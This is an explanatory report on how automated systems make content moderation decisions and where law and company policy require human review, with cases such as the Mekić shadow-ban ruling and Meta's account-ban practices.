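# Human review limits for AI in content moderation and trust-and-safety decisions

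## How automated moderation works and where people enter it

Content moderation means enforcing an online service's rules about what users may post and how they may behave. The part of a company that writes and enforces those rules is called trust and safety. Its staff can remove a post, limit who sees it, close the account behind it or report the user to the authorities. Software has done some of this work for nearly twenty years. In 2007, YouTube announced a system for matching uploads against copyrighted material, as Kayyali recounts in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025). Software now makes most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, an independent body of human rights experts that examines how Meta enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram.

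The effects of these decisions on users range from minor to severe, so companies and lawmakers have to decide which steps software may take alone. An automatic action is an enforcement step that software takes without a person approving that case first. Under prior review, a person examines the case and decides before the action takes effect. An oversight boundary is the written rule that lists the actions an AI system may not take without prior review.

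### From upload to suspicion

TikTok removed a video as misinformation on 18 May 2026, the same day a user posted it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires TikTok to give the user its reasons and file them in a public database. *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok's entry for this video, lists the detection as automated and the decision as "Fully automated". TikTok did not specify what kind of software it used. A post can be flagged by a match with a known file, a trained classifier, a language model that reads the written policy, or another user's report.

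Matching is the oldest method. The service converts an image or video into a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of files already on a list of banned material. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built PhotoDNA on this principle in 2009 to find child sexual abuse images. Matching only finds files that someone has already put on the list. When the Oversight Board took up a sexualised deepfake of an Indian public figure, it learned that Meta had not added the image to its matching bank. Meta had relied on press reports to add a similar image of an American, but the Indian case had received no such coverage. If someone adds an innocent file to the list by mistake, the software will take down every copy of it.

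New files have no match, so services use classifiers to assess them. A classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples people have labelled, then estimates how likely each new post is to break a particular rule. The company sets a confidence threshold, and the system acts automatically on posts that score above it. It sends other posts to a person or leaves them alone. Kayyali writes that platforms have used hate speech classifiers this way, removing posts automatically only at a very high level of confidence.

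Classifiers make their most visible mistakes with context. One removed an Instagram picture showing symptoms of breast cancer, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese and Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes. Meta then improved how its software reads text inside images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers an extra 2,500 posts that the older system would have removed. The Oversight Board also describes the reverse failure. A Polish post showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems missed the reference to suicide and left the post up.

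Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a platform's written policy as input, judge a post against it and produce an explanation. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, that running one on every post is often too slow and expensive for a large platform. Platforms therefore tend to reserve the models for ambiguous cases that smaller, faster classifiers handle badly, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. Meta began by using them for a second opinion before some enforcement actions, and plans to move more of its review to them over the next few years. In tests that the survey cites, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML tended to find too little abuse, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which their developers had tuned for safety using human feedback, tended to find too much. All four models are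 old, but these tendencies seem to have come from how the developers trained them, so a company that switches models may go from finding too little abuse to finding too much, or the reverse.

Users report the remaining suspected violations. Another TikTok removal that same evening, under the rule against harassment and bullying, followed a report to TikTok (*Statement of reason details*, 2026). The DSA adds a formal procedure for reporting illegal content and gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. Few actions begin with a formal notice. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted about 186,000 such Facebook actions in the second half of 2025, against nearly 184 million that Facebook took on its own initiative under its own rules. A report does not guarantee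 that a person will look at the post, since software often sorts the reports as well.

### How often a flag is right

A service commits a wrongful action, or false positive, when it acts against someone who broke no rule, and a missed violation, or false negative, when it takes no action on a real breach. Precision and recall measure how well a classifier avoids these errors. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags.

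Suppose a service receives 10 million posts a day, and 0.1% of them break a rule. A classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Breaks no rule | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is 95%. Precision is only 8.7%, because 9,500 of the 109,400 flagged posts are violations, so more than nine in ten flagged posts are innocent. Precision is this low because violations have a low base rate, meaning they are a small share of all posts. Innocent posts outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces over ten times as many flags as correctly catching 95% of violations. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1,056 innocent posts a day, or roughly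 one in 9,500.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system sorts correctly, hides the problem. It is 99% in this example, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Platforms' reported accuracy can mislead in the same way. In figures that Trujillo and colleagues gathered from EU transparency reports for the second half of 2025, Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall for its automated systems. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content and 0.15% recall. YouTube's recall is so low that an unusual calculation method seems more likely than a filter that misses nearly everything.

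Whether the 99,900 mistaken flags in the example turn into wrongful actions, and how much harm they do, depends on what the service does next.

### The ladder of actions

The mildest response is a label or a warning screen that users must click through to see the post. A platform can also restrict the post to adults, stop people from interacting with it, demote it so that fewer people see it, disable access to it, or remove it. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical specification for the DSA database, lists all these options as well as measures against the user: suspending or ending payments, withdrawing part or all of the service, and suspending or terminating the account. The specification does not rank the options, which appear here roughly in order of their effect on the user, from lightest to heaviest.

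Account disablement, the permanent closure of a user's account, is about the most severe action a service can take on its own authority. A report to the police or a child-protection body goes further, because the company no longer controls what follows. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million child exploitation reports in three months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives them.

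Software can take several enforcement actions at once. Kayyali writes that when a platform uses AI to detect child sexual abuse material, it is likely to take the file down immediately and share the hash with the National Center, and likely also to suspend the account or freeze its posting features.

An account can also be disabled gradually, because platforms record each account's violations and impose heavier penalties as they accumulate. The Oversight Board has warned that automation can make violations accumulate quickly enough to disable an account. Each removal may seem minor enough to leave to software, but together they can close an account that no person has examined. A company that wants human review before any account is disabled has to write its rule to cover accumulated violations.

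### Three places for a person

Software removed the TikTok video posted on 18 May without prior human review. On the same day, TikTok took down another video under the same misinformation rule. Software had also detected that video, but TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026) for it lists the decision as "Not Automated". If TikTok filled in the form correctly, a person made the decision before the video came down, which is prior review. The user had posted the video ten days earlier. The form has no field for when the software flagged the video, so how much of that delay came from waiting for a reviewer is unknown. Prior review always takes some time, and people can keep watching a post during that time unless the service hides it.

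Human review can instead come after the action has taken effect, when the user appeals. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A user who never appeals may get no human review.

People can also supervise the system as a whole by rechecking a sample of past decisions by hand and adjusting the software or the threshold if they find too many errors. Such checks can produce figures like those Meta published for the third quarter of 2025, when more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, but Meta can't use that rate to identify and restore wrongly removed posts outside the cases it rechecked. The way people label samples can also change. Meta's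 measurements showed more nudity and graphic violence on both platforms that quarter, and more bullying on Facebook, which the company attributed largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected its labelling.

"Human in the loop" is a common description of all three arrangements, since a person has some influence on outcomes in each. Kath and colleagues use the phrase for people who check a model's training data, which is supervision of the system, and they place the review of flagged posts and the handling of appeals in a single stage. The phrase does not specify when a person is involved, so a company can truthfully claim a human in the loop while its software closes accounts that nobody has looked at. Timing determines what that person can prevent. A reviewer on appeal can reverse a removal, and an auditor can improve future removals, but only prior review can stop a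 wrongful action before it reaches the user. For that reason, only prior review is an oversight boundary in the strict sense.

### How much enforcement is automatic

TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated means "without human review", according to Social Media Today's (2026) report on the company's DSA disclosure. That is about 98 million uploads that no person reviewed before they came down, though people may still have dealt with appeals. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU at the time, down from 6,354 in its October 2024 report.

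The figure for all platforms together is lower. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, 43% of them for "fully automated decisions". The 367 platforms that filed them include online shops, and unsafe or prohibited products are the second most common violation listed. The eight largest social media platforms filed about 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, so they probably account for a minority of the total.

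For every statement, a platform must say separately whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The 43% refers to the decision, so it excludes posts that a classifier found and a person then removed.

Platforms fill in these fields themselves, and inconsistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, even though its moderation was almost instantaneous. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their periodic reports but classed no decision in the database as fully automated. The 43% figure is therefore, if anything, probably too low.

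TikTok's claims about quality should be read with similar care. For the second half of 2025, the company said that its software had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. In its EU filing for the same period, TikTok reported 97.6% precision and 93.8% recall for its systems. Recall should be calculated against all violations on the platform, including those nobody found. The repeated 93.8% figure suggests that TikTok instead reported the share of known violations that software handled, which would make recall look higher than it is.

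All these percentages leave out posts that software checked and left up, because a platform files a statement only when it restricts something. The database counts a warning label and a terminated account as one decision each. TikTok's 94.1% covers only the removal of uploads, so it doesn't measure how often a person approved an account closure.

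## What the law treats as a consequential decision

A consequential decision is one that affects a person seriously enough that law or company policy requires human involvement. Lawmakers identify these decisions in two main ways. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, whether a decision qualifies depends on how much it affects the particular person. The EU's Platform Work Directive and a Colorado law on AI instead list certain kinds of decision in advance. Someone who loses an online account may get strong protection under one approach and none under the other.

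### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal effect on them, or affects them in a similarly significant way. It doesn't apply if a moderator genuinely decides the case, however severe the outcome, or if the outcome is trivial, even if no person was involved. A company can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. In cases about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA and about Uber drivers, courts have examined how much a human reviewer must contribute.

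A legal effect is a change to someone's legal status or rights. Taking down a post rarely causes one, so moderation cases usually depend on whether the effect was "similarly significant", a phrase the GDPR leaves undefined. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, relies on criteria from 2018, which appear in the consultation draft of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). A decision qualifies if it could do any one of three things: significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices; have a prolonged or permanent impact; or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. None of the criteria sets a numerical threshold, such as a sum of money or a length of suspension, so companies have to use their judgement.

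The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person objects. Software may take a significant decision alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

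The human intervention that Article 22 provides for can come after a decision has taken effect, so software can make even a decision serious enough to fall under the article without prior review. A company that looks to the GDPR to decide when human oversight is required will find a ban with wide exceptions, and most of the argument about moderation is over whether those exceptions apply.

### How the UK regulator applies the test

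The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* advises online services to check each stage of their moderation process against Article 22. In one example, a system removes everything a classifier labels as violent above a set confidence score. These decisions are solely automated because nobody looks at the individual posts.

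Whether a moderation decision has a significant effect depends on the user. The ICO gives the example of a video creator who earns most of their income from their videos. Software classifies one video as a breach of the rules and removes it, which has a significant impact on the creator's income, so Article 22 applies. If the same software removed the same video from the account of someone who posts for friends, the effect would probably be too small for Article 22 to apply.

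This makes the test hard to apply in advance. The service in the ICO's example has a mechanism for identifying which of its automated decisions have significant effects, but the guidance doesn't explain how such a mechanism would work. A platform that shares advertising revenue knows what it pays each creator, but not whether that money is the creator's main income or a small addition to a salary. It knows even less about a florist who earns nothing from the platform but finds most of her customers through it. The platform could ask users about their livelihoods, but it would then hold more personal data about everyone to protect a few, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more than necessary.

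Under the ICO's guidance, Article 22 doesn't apply to some matching systems, although the rest of data protection law does. One example is a tool that removes links to known child sexual abuse material by comparing them with a list of web addresses. People have already checked the addresses and decided what should happen to any link that matches, so in the ICO's view the tool only carries out their decision. This reasoning covers exact matches. Perceptual hashing, the technique behind PhotoDNA, also recognises altered copies of a file, so the software has to determine whether two files are similar enough to match. The ICO considers such systems more likely to be making decisions of their own.

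The exemption makes sense for taking down a link, but it is much less convincing if the service also closes the account that posted it. The people who compiled the list judged the material without knowing anything about the user, who might have been hacked or might have shared the link to warn others. Closing the account is a separate decision about a person, and no one made that decision by adding the link to the list.

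The ICO has marked this guidance as under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed UK law. Since February 2026, companies in the UK have had more freedom to let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive information such as health or religion. The new rules still apply to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so the creator example remains a useful guide to which decisions count. For most of these decisions, the guidance's list of exceptions is out of date.

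### Removal and suspension under EU guidelines

In the EU, the EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026, replacing the consultation draft from a year earlier. The board's guidelines don't bind courts, but national regulators generally follow them when they enforce the GDPR.

In its draft, the EDPB considered it "possible" that some decisions to remove allegedly illegal content could significantly affect the person who posted it, and "likely" that suspending someone the platform believes is abusing the service would do so. The harms it mentioned from mistaken enforcement included damage to a suspended user's reputation and limits on lawful speech. The passage on suspension concerns a DSA rule under which platforms suspend, for a reasonable period, people who frequently post manifestly illegal content or submit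 baseless complaints. Permanently closing an account should be at least as likely to count as a significant effect, since the board's criteria include a prolonged or permanent impact.

Companies and business associations submitted 18 of the 33 responses to the consultation, and some respondents objected to applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. The EDPB's report on the consultation (2026) describes a change that partly meets this objection. The final guidelines recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and treat the DSA as providing the safeguards that Article 22 requires when a law authorises automated decisions. None of the reported changes withdraws the view that a removal or suspension can be significant, but the board has made it easier for a platform to argue that software may take such a decision.

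The reference to public interest matters because Article 22 also bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about someone's religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality, unless the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest based in law. Software that looks for hate speech will almost always have to process posts about religion and ethnicity, and few users would consent to having their posts checked. Without the public interest exception, a platform would have trouble defending any significant decision that such software made alone.

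It is less clear how much moderation the DSA authorises in this way. The EDPB points to Article 16(6), which deals with automated handling of notices about illegal content. Only a tiny share of Facebook's actions begin with such a notice. If the authorisation extends only to notices, platforms need another exception for almost all their moderation. The obvious candidate is the exception for performing a contract with the user. In its UK guidance, the ICO accepted that enforcing terms of service might qualify, but only where automation is more than just useful for performing the contract. A platform with billions of posts can easily make that argument for removals, but less easily for account closures, because there are far fewer of them and people could more realistically review them.

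In its guidelines, the EDPB also does not rule out that Article 22 applies to a recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks posts for each user, when the consequences for someone are serious. A Dutch court had already considered whether hiding a user could be serious enough.

### The user X hid from search

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD candidate, posted on X about criticism of the EU's plans to tackle child sexual abuse material. The item he shared included the term "child pornography", according to NL Times. Other users soon told him that they couldn't find his account, as Universiteit Leiden's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) recounts. X had shadow banned him, meaning it had made him less visible without telling him. He could still log in and read other people's posts, so he saw no sign of the ban.

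The Amsterdam District Court ruled on two cases brought by Mekić in July 2024. In the one concerning the DSA, it found that X had broken the law by hiding his account from search suggestions without a proper statement of reasons and by failing to give users a single point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). The court rejected X's argument that the duty to give reasons didn't apply because it had restricted the whole account, not just a post. It also awarded Mekić damages, which Leerssen (2024, *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*) believed to be the first under the DSA.

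The other case concerned Article 22. Mekić had asked X for his personal data and found the response inadequate. People who are subject to an Article 22 decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it, so the court had to decide whether the shadow ban was such a decision. It held that it was, because software had imposed the restriction and it significantly affected Mekić, who used the account for his work. X had not deleted his account or withheld any money from him, and a person who used X only to read the news might not have noticed the restriction. But someone who relies on a platform to be known in his field can lose contacts and opportunities when people search for him and find nothing.

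The court gave X a month to explain how its software had reached the decision, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day it was late. Out-Law News reports that the order also covered X's "reputation scores", the labels on his account, and Guano, an internal system that records the actions X has taken against a user. X appealed, and on 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the company to give him extensive access to his data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. The same source describes the restriction as temporary.

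So a temporary restriction that removed nothing can still be significant for some users. The ruling is narrow because it rests on one man's professional use of one account, and a company can't infer from it how the next user would fare. Mekić also sought an explanation, and the court ordered X to give him one, but it did not require a person at X to approve future shadow bans. A court in Ghent treated Meta similarly. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that the court found Meta had infringed the GDPR by failing to disclose its use of automated decision-making in a shadow ban, or the logic and expected consequences.

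### Laws that name the decisions

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who find work through an app, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers, including the self-employed. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The worker doesn't have to show that the decision harmed them, and the platform can't rely on consent or its terms of service to let software decide. This is an oversight boundary in the strict sense because it requires human review before the decision takes effect.

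The article also covers any other decision of "equivalent detriment", so the list leaves some uncertainty about which decisions count. For example, someone would have to judge whether cutting a driver off from the best-paid trips for a month is as damaging as a short suspension.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, workers there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. In early October 2026, drivers and riders therefore couldn't yet count on the directive's requirement for a human decision in every EU country, but they could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

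Colorado's 2024 law on AI defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something in a listed field, or on what it costs them. The fields were education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The wording about significant effects closely resembles Article 22, but in Colorado it applied only within those eight fields. The law required that people have a chance to appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. This placed human review later in the process than the Platform Work Directive does.

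The 2024 law never took effect. Colorado's lawmakers first postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new act still defines consequential decisions by field, and social media accounts are not among the fields it lists. A social media company that uses AI to screen job applicants in Colorado is making the kind of decision the act is meant to cover, but one that uses AI to close a user's account almost certainly isn't, even if the user has kept fifteen years of photographs and contacts there.

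### Three decisions under each test

The differences are easier to see when each law is applied to the same three decisions. Suppose software, acting alone, removes a comment from someone's personal account, stops a video creator's advertising revenue for a month, or closes the only account through which a small shop sells its goods.

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | Colorado's list |
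|---|---|---|---|
| Comment removed | Usually not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Month without advertising revenue | Covered if the creator depends on the money | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Shop's only sales account closed | Covered for a sole trader, doubtful for a company | Not covered | Probably not covered |

The comment is the easiest case, because removing it won't normally change anyone's circumstances and comment removal is on neither list. Article 22 could still apply in an unusual case, such as when a tradesman's reply to a damaging accusation was removed and he lost customers as a result. If the removal later counts towards disabling the account, that decision needs its own assessment under Article 22.

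Whether demonetisation, the suspension of payments, counts as a significant decision depends almost entirely on the creator's finances. The ICO lists effects on someone's financial circumstances as an example of significance, and the creator in its example lost income from a single video. A full-time creator who loses a month's revenue from all their videos has a stronger claim, while a hobbyist who would have earned €4 has hardly any. Resuming payments after a month doesn't rule this out, since the restriction on Mekić was also temporary.

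The Platform Work Directive probably does not help creators. It covers platforms that organise work requested by a customer, such as meal delivery, whereas most creators decide for themselves what to film, without a customer's request. Colorado's list includes employment and financial services, and a creator might argue that a share of advertising revenue falls under one of these, but neither term naturally describes it.

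Whether Article 22 covers the shop depends on its legal form, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. A sole trader whose only sales channel disappears overnight has a very strong case that the effect is significant. If the same trader had held the account through a limited company, she would have lost the same income, but the platform could answer that its decision was about a business. She might reply that the software had judged her personally, perhaps by linking her to an account the platform had closed before, and the outcome would then depend on what data it had used. A company can at least use the complaints system that the DSA requires, in which software alone may not decide the complaint.

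The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover the shop owner, because she sells goods and the platform doesn't organise her labour. Colorado's list of consequential decisions doesn't cover her either, unless a court accepts that a sales account is an employment opportunity.

Once the directive is in national law, a food delivery app will need a person to decide before it suspends a rider for even a single afternoon, even if he has another job and barely notices the loss. Under Article 22, that suspension might well be too minor to count. Yet a marketplace that can rely on one of the exceptions may still let software close the sole trader's account and offer her human review afterwards, even though she loses her whole business.

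## How organisations rank actions and draw the line

The law settles few moderation cases in advance, so companies set most oversight boundaries themselves. They have to rank their enforcement actions by the damage each could do, then decide how much human review each needs. Five factors matter most: how badly a mistake would hurt the person, whether the company could undo it, how much a delay would harm other people, how many people the action affects, and whether software will repeat the decision in other cases.

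### What makes an action severe

The harm an action does to a person depends on circumstances that companies mostly can't see, so they have to rank actions by type and adjust for what they do know, such as advertising revenue, follower numbers and the alleged violation. For example, closing an innocent person's account for child exploitation does more harm than closing it for spam.

Companies partly decide whether an account closure can be undone. Meta has told some users that it will permanently delete their information and that they can't request another review, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lets people log in and export their data after it bans them for breaking its usage policy, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. A wrongly banned user therefore loses less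 at Anthropic. But no company can undo every loss. It can't recall a police report, and a post about tonight's march is useless if it's restored next week.

Waiting for human review can also cause harm. If a user threatens to kill someone, the target may be at risk for as long as the account stays open, but a rushed decision to close it permanently may be wrong. A company can have software freeze the account at once and have a person decide, before the freeze expires, whether to close it. The freeze needs a fixed time limit, because an indefinite freeze would in effect close the account without anyone having approved it.

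An action against one account can affect many people. In October 2026, on a weekend of nationwide protests against President Trump's policies, Meta's software removed accounts belonging to No Kings, the movement behind the protests. Meta apologised and blamed a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). A reviewer who knew about the protests could have recognised that the movement's account was likely to be unusually busy that weekend. The Oversight Board said the accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for selected users, which would probably have prevented the error.

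### How one mistake removed many posts

The most easily overlooked factor is whether software will apply a decision to other copies of the same content. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but a Meta reviewer mistakenly added it to a matching bank for criminal organisations, which software uses to find copies of banned images. In January 2022 the software removed the user's post, which had been viewed three times.

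Software removed other copies too, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals, but the image stayed in the bank, where it could trigger further removals. The success rate set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta still hadn't taken the image out a month later, when the Board raised the case. The company then restored the remaining posts and reversed the resulting strikes and account restrictions. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

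Decisions that software copies to other posts deserve their own place in the ranking, because one mistake is repeated on every copy. Suppose reviewers make the wrong decision 1% of the time. If they judge 1,000 posts separately, they will wrongly remove about 10. If they judge one image and software applies the answer to 1,000 copies, there is a 99% chance of no wrongful removals and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is still 10, but the wrongful removals happen all at once and affect everyone who shared the image. Double-checking the copied decision also takes only one more review, compared with 1,000 for the separate decisions.

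Meta told the Oversight Board that it already required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. If that rule was in force when the reviewer added the cartoon, two people got it wrong. The Board concentrated on correcting such mistakes. It recommended that Meta reassess, within a set time, banked images whose removals users often appeal successfully. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find patterns of wrongful removal.

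### Eight actions ranked

The table below is an illustration, not any company's policy. "None" means no routine review, though the user can still appeal. "Sampled" means people check a share of the decisions afterwards.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Harm if delayed | People affected | Copied to other cases? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a spam comment | Low | Yes | Low | Few | No | None |
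| Remove a post as hate speech | Moderate | Mostly | Moderate | Few | No | Sampled |
| Freeze an account for 24 hours after a death threat | Moderate | Mostly | Very high | Few | No | One named reviewer before the freeze ends |
| Stop a creator's payments for a month | High | Yes, with back pay | Low | Few | No | One named reviewer |
| Permanently close a personal account | High | Only if the data survives | Low once frozen | Few | No | One named reviewer |
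| Permanently close a protest movement's account | High | Not if the protest has passed | Low once frozen | Many | No | Two |
| Add a political image to a matching bank | Moderate for each post | Slowly | Varies | Unknown, possibly thousands | Yes | Two |
| Report a user to the police for a threat | Very high | No | Very high | Few | No | Two, with the second afterwards if life is at risk |

Harm and reversibility set the starting level of review. Low harm requires no review, moderate harm requires sampling, high harm requires one named reviewer, and very high harm that the company can't undo requires two. An action moves up one level if it affects many people and another if software will repeat it. Removing one copy of an image requires only sampling, but adding the image to the matching bank meets both conditions and so requires two reviewers. Urgency changes when the review happens but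 doesn't reduce it. The 24-hour freeze is an exception to the scale because someone has to decide what happens when it ends.

Reasonable people would rank some of these actions differently. A platform that pays most of its creators a few euros a month could review only a sample of those creators' suspensions and keep named reviewers for larger accounts. A service with a hundred users might have a person review everything except spam. A full ranking should also include account recovery, since hackers apparently used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts in 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*.

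### Meta's boundary of March 2026

In March 2026, Meta described in two places, with different wording, which decisions people would keep as it moved more enforcement to AI. In a newsroom post, Meta (2026) wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in the riskiest decisions, "such as appeals of account disablement or reports to law enforcement". On its transparency site, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it made its expert teams responsible for "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement".

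The second wording is a much stronger promise because it requires a person to decide each appeal. Under the first, people could play a key role just by designing the software that decides appeals and checking a sample of the results. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports complaints from banned users that software rejected their appeals as well. If they are right, Meta has broken the promise on its transparency site but not necessarily the one in its newsroom.

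The newsroom post covers a wider range of police reports than the transparency page, which mentions informing law enforcement "when required by law" and so leaves out voluntary reports. For a voluntary report about a violent threat, Meta's only specific commitment is the "key role" described in the newsroom post.

Meta doesn't promise in either place that a person will examine an account before the company disables it, only that people will be involved if the user appeals. Both lists are only examples, and Meta may well use people in other decisions, but users can't hold it to that. Meta also plans to move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the technology has consistently outperformed its existing systems in tests. Fewer mistakes would be an improvement, but each wrongful closure would do as much harm as before, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which actions software should take on its own.

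### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI has made a stronger commitment than Meta for at least some cases. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) deals mainly with violence. Trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer review. OpenAI says it revokes access once it has determined that a user has committed a "bannable offense", so human review appears to come before the ban.

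Six days later, OpenAI updated its general moderation page, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which says only that its team "may review flagged content". The difference may be one of scope, because the general page covers every kind of violation and few people would expect a human to review each spam account. But this wording leaves OpenAI free to let software decide whether to ban a user for something other than violence.

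OpenAI sets a firmer rule for its customers, forbidding them to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These are actions that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. The areas it names include employment, housing, credit and law enforcement. Like Colorado's law, the list omits online accounts, but the areas are given as examples, so a shop's only sales account might qualify. The rule doesn't specify whether the review must come before the action.

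In its published account of enforcement, Anthropic does not promise review before it acts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year. That is about 63,000 bans a day. If reviewers spent two minutes on each, Anthropic would need around 260 people working eight hours a day, including weekends.

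Reviewing every ban beforehand would therefore be expensive, but it may not be necessary. Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location, which software can check without judging the user's intent. A ban for repeated violations of the usage policy can depend on how someone interprets the user's conversations. A company could leave location bans to software and require a person to review the others. Anthropic doesn't break down its total number of bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many such a rule would cover.

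### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on permanently closing an account, in a case Meta itself had referred. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and its owner had used it to attack a journalist. Two posts showed her face with a bullseye over it, and a third directed a sexual insult at her.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* explains that the journalist got Meta to act because she knew people who worked there. They passed her complaints to internal teams twice. After the first review, Meta removed the insult and gave the account a strike, its term for a recorded violation, but took no action on the threats. Only the second review identified the threats, and Meta then permanently disabled the account, along with others linked to the same man. The Board agreed that the threats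 justified closing the account but was seriously concerned that Meta hadn't reviewed them promptly.

Meta can permanently close an account in two ways. The first is for accumulating strikes up to a set threshold. Severe strikes have their own threshold, and all strikes expire after a year. The second, which the Oversight Board calls "one and done", is for a single egregious violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence. The journalist's attacker was close to the strikes threshold but hadn't reached it, so Meta closed his account for a single violation.

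Rules on when a human must review a decision have to cover one-and-done cases as well as accumulated strikes, because a single mistake in a one-and-done case is enough to close an account. The Board wants companies to prioritise human review of borderline appeals, especially in these cases, and doesn't regard an appeal as effective if it goes through the same automated process as the original decision. It received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said Meta had closed their accounts for child exploitation content they had never posted. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common such mistakes are.

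People handled both escalated reviews, so human involvement alone didn't protect the journalist. The Oversight Board found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding when a safety risk justified permanently closing an account. Reviewers were to consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board found so broad that different reviewers could reach very different outcomes on the same facts. It suggested that this might explain why Meta had failed to act on the threats. Another possible explanation is that the first team looked only at the insult. More detailed criteria would help with either problem if they required reviewers to check an account's other recent posts about the same person. The Board also warned against making criteria too detailed, since reviewers who mechanically follow a checklist can miss a threat that it doesn't describe.

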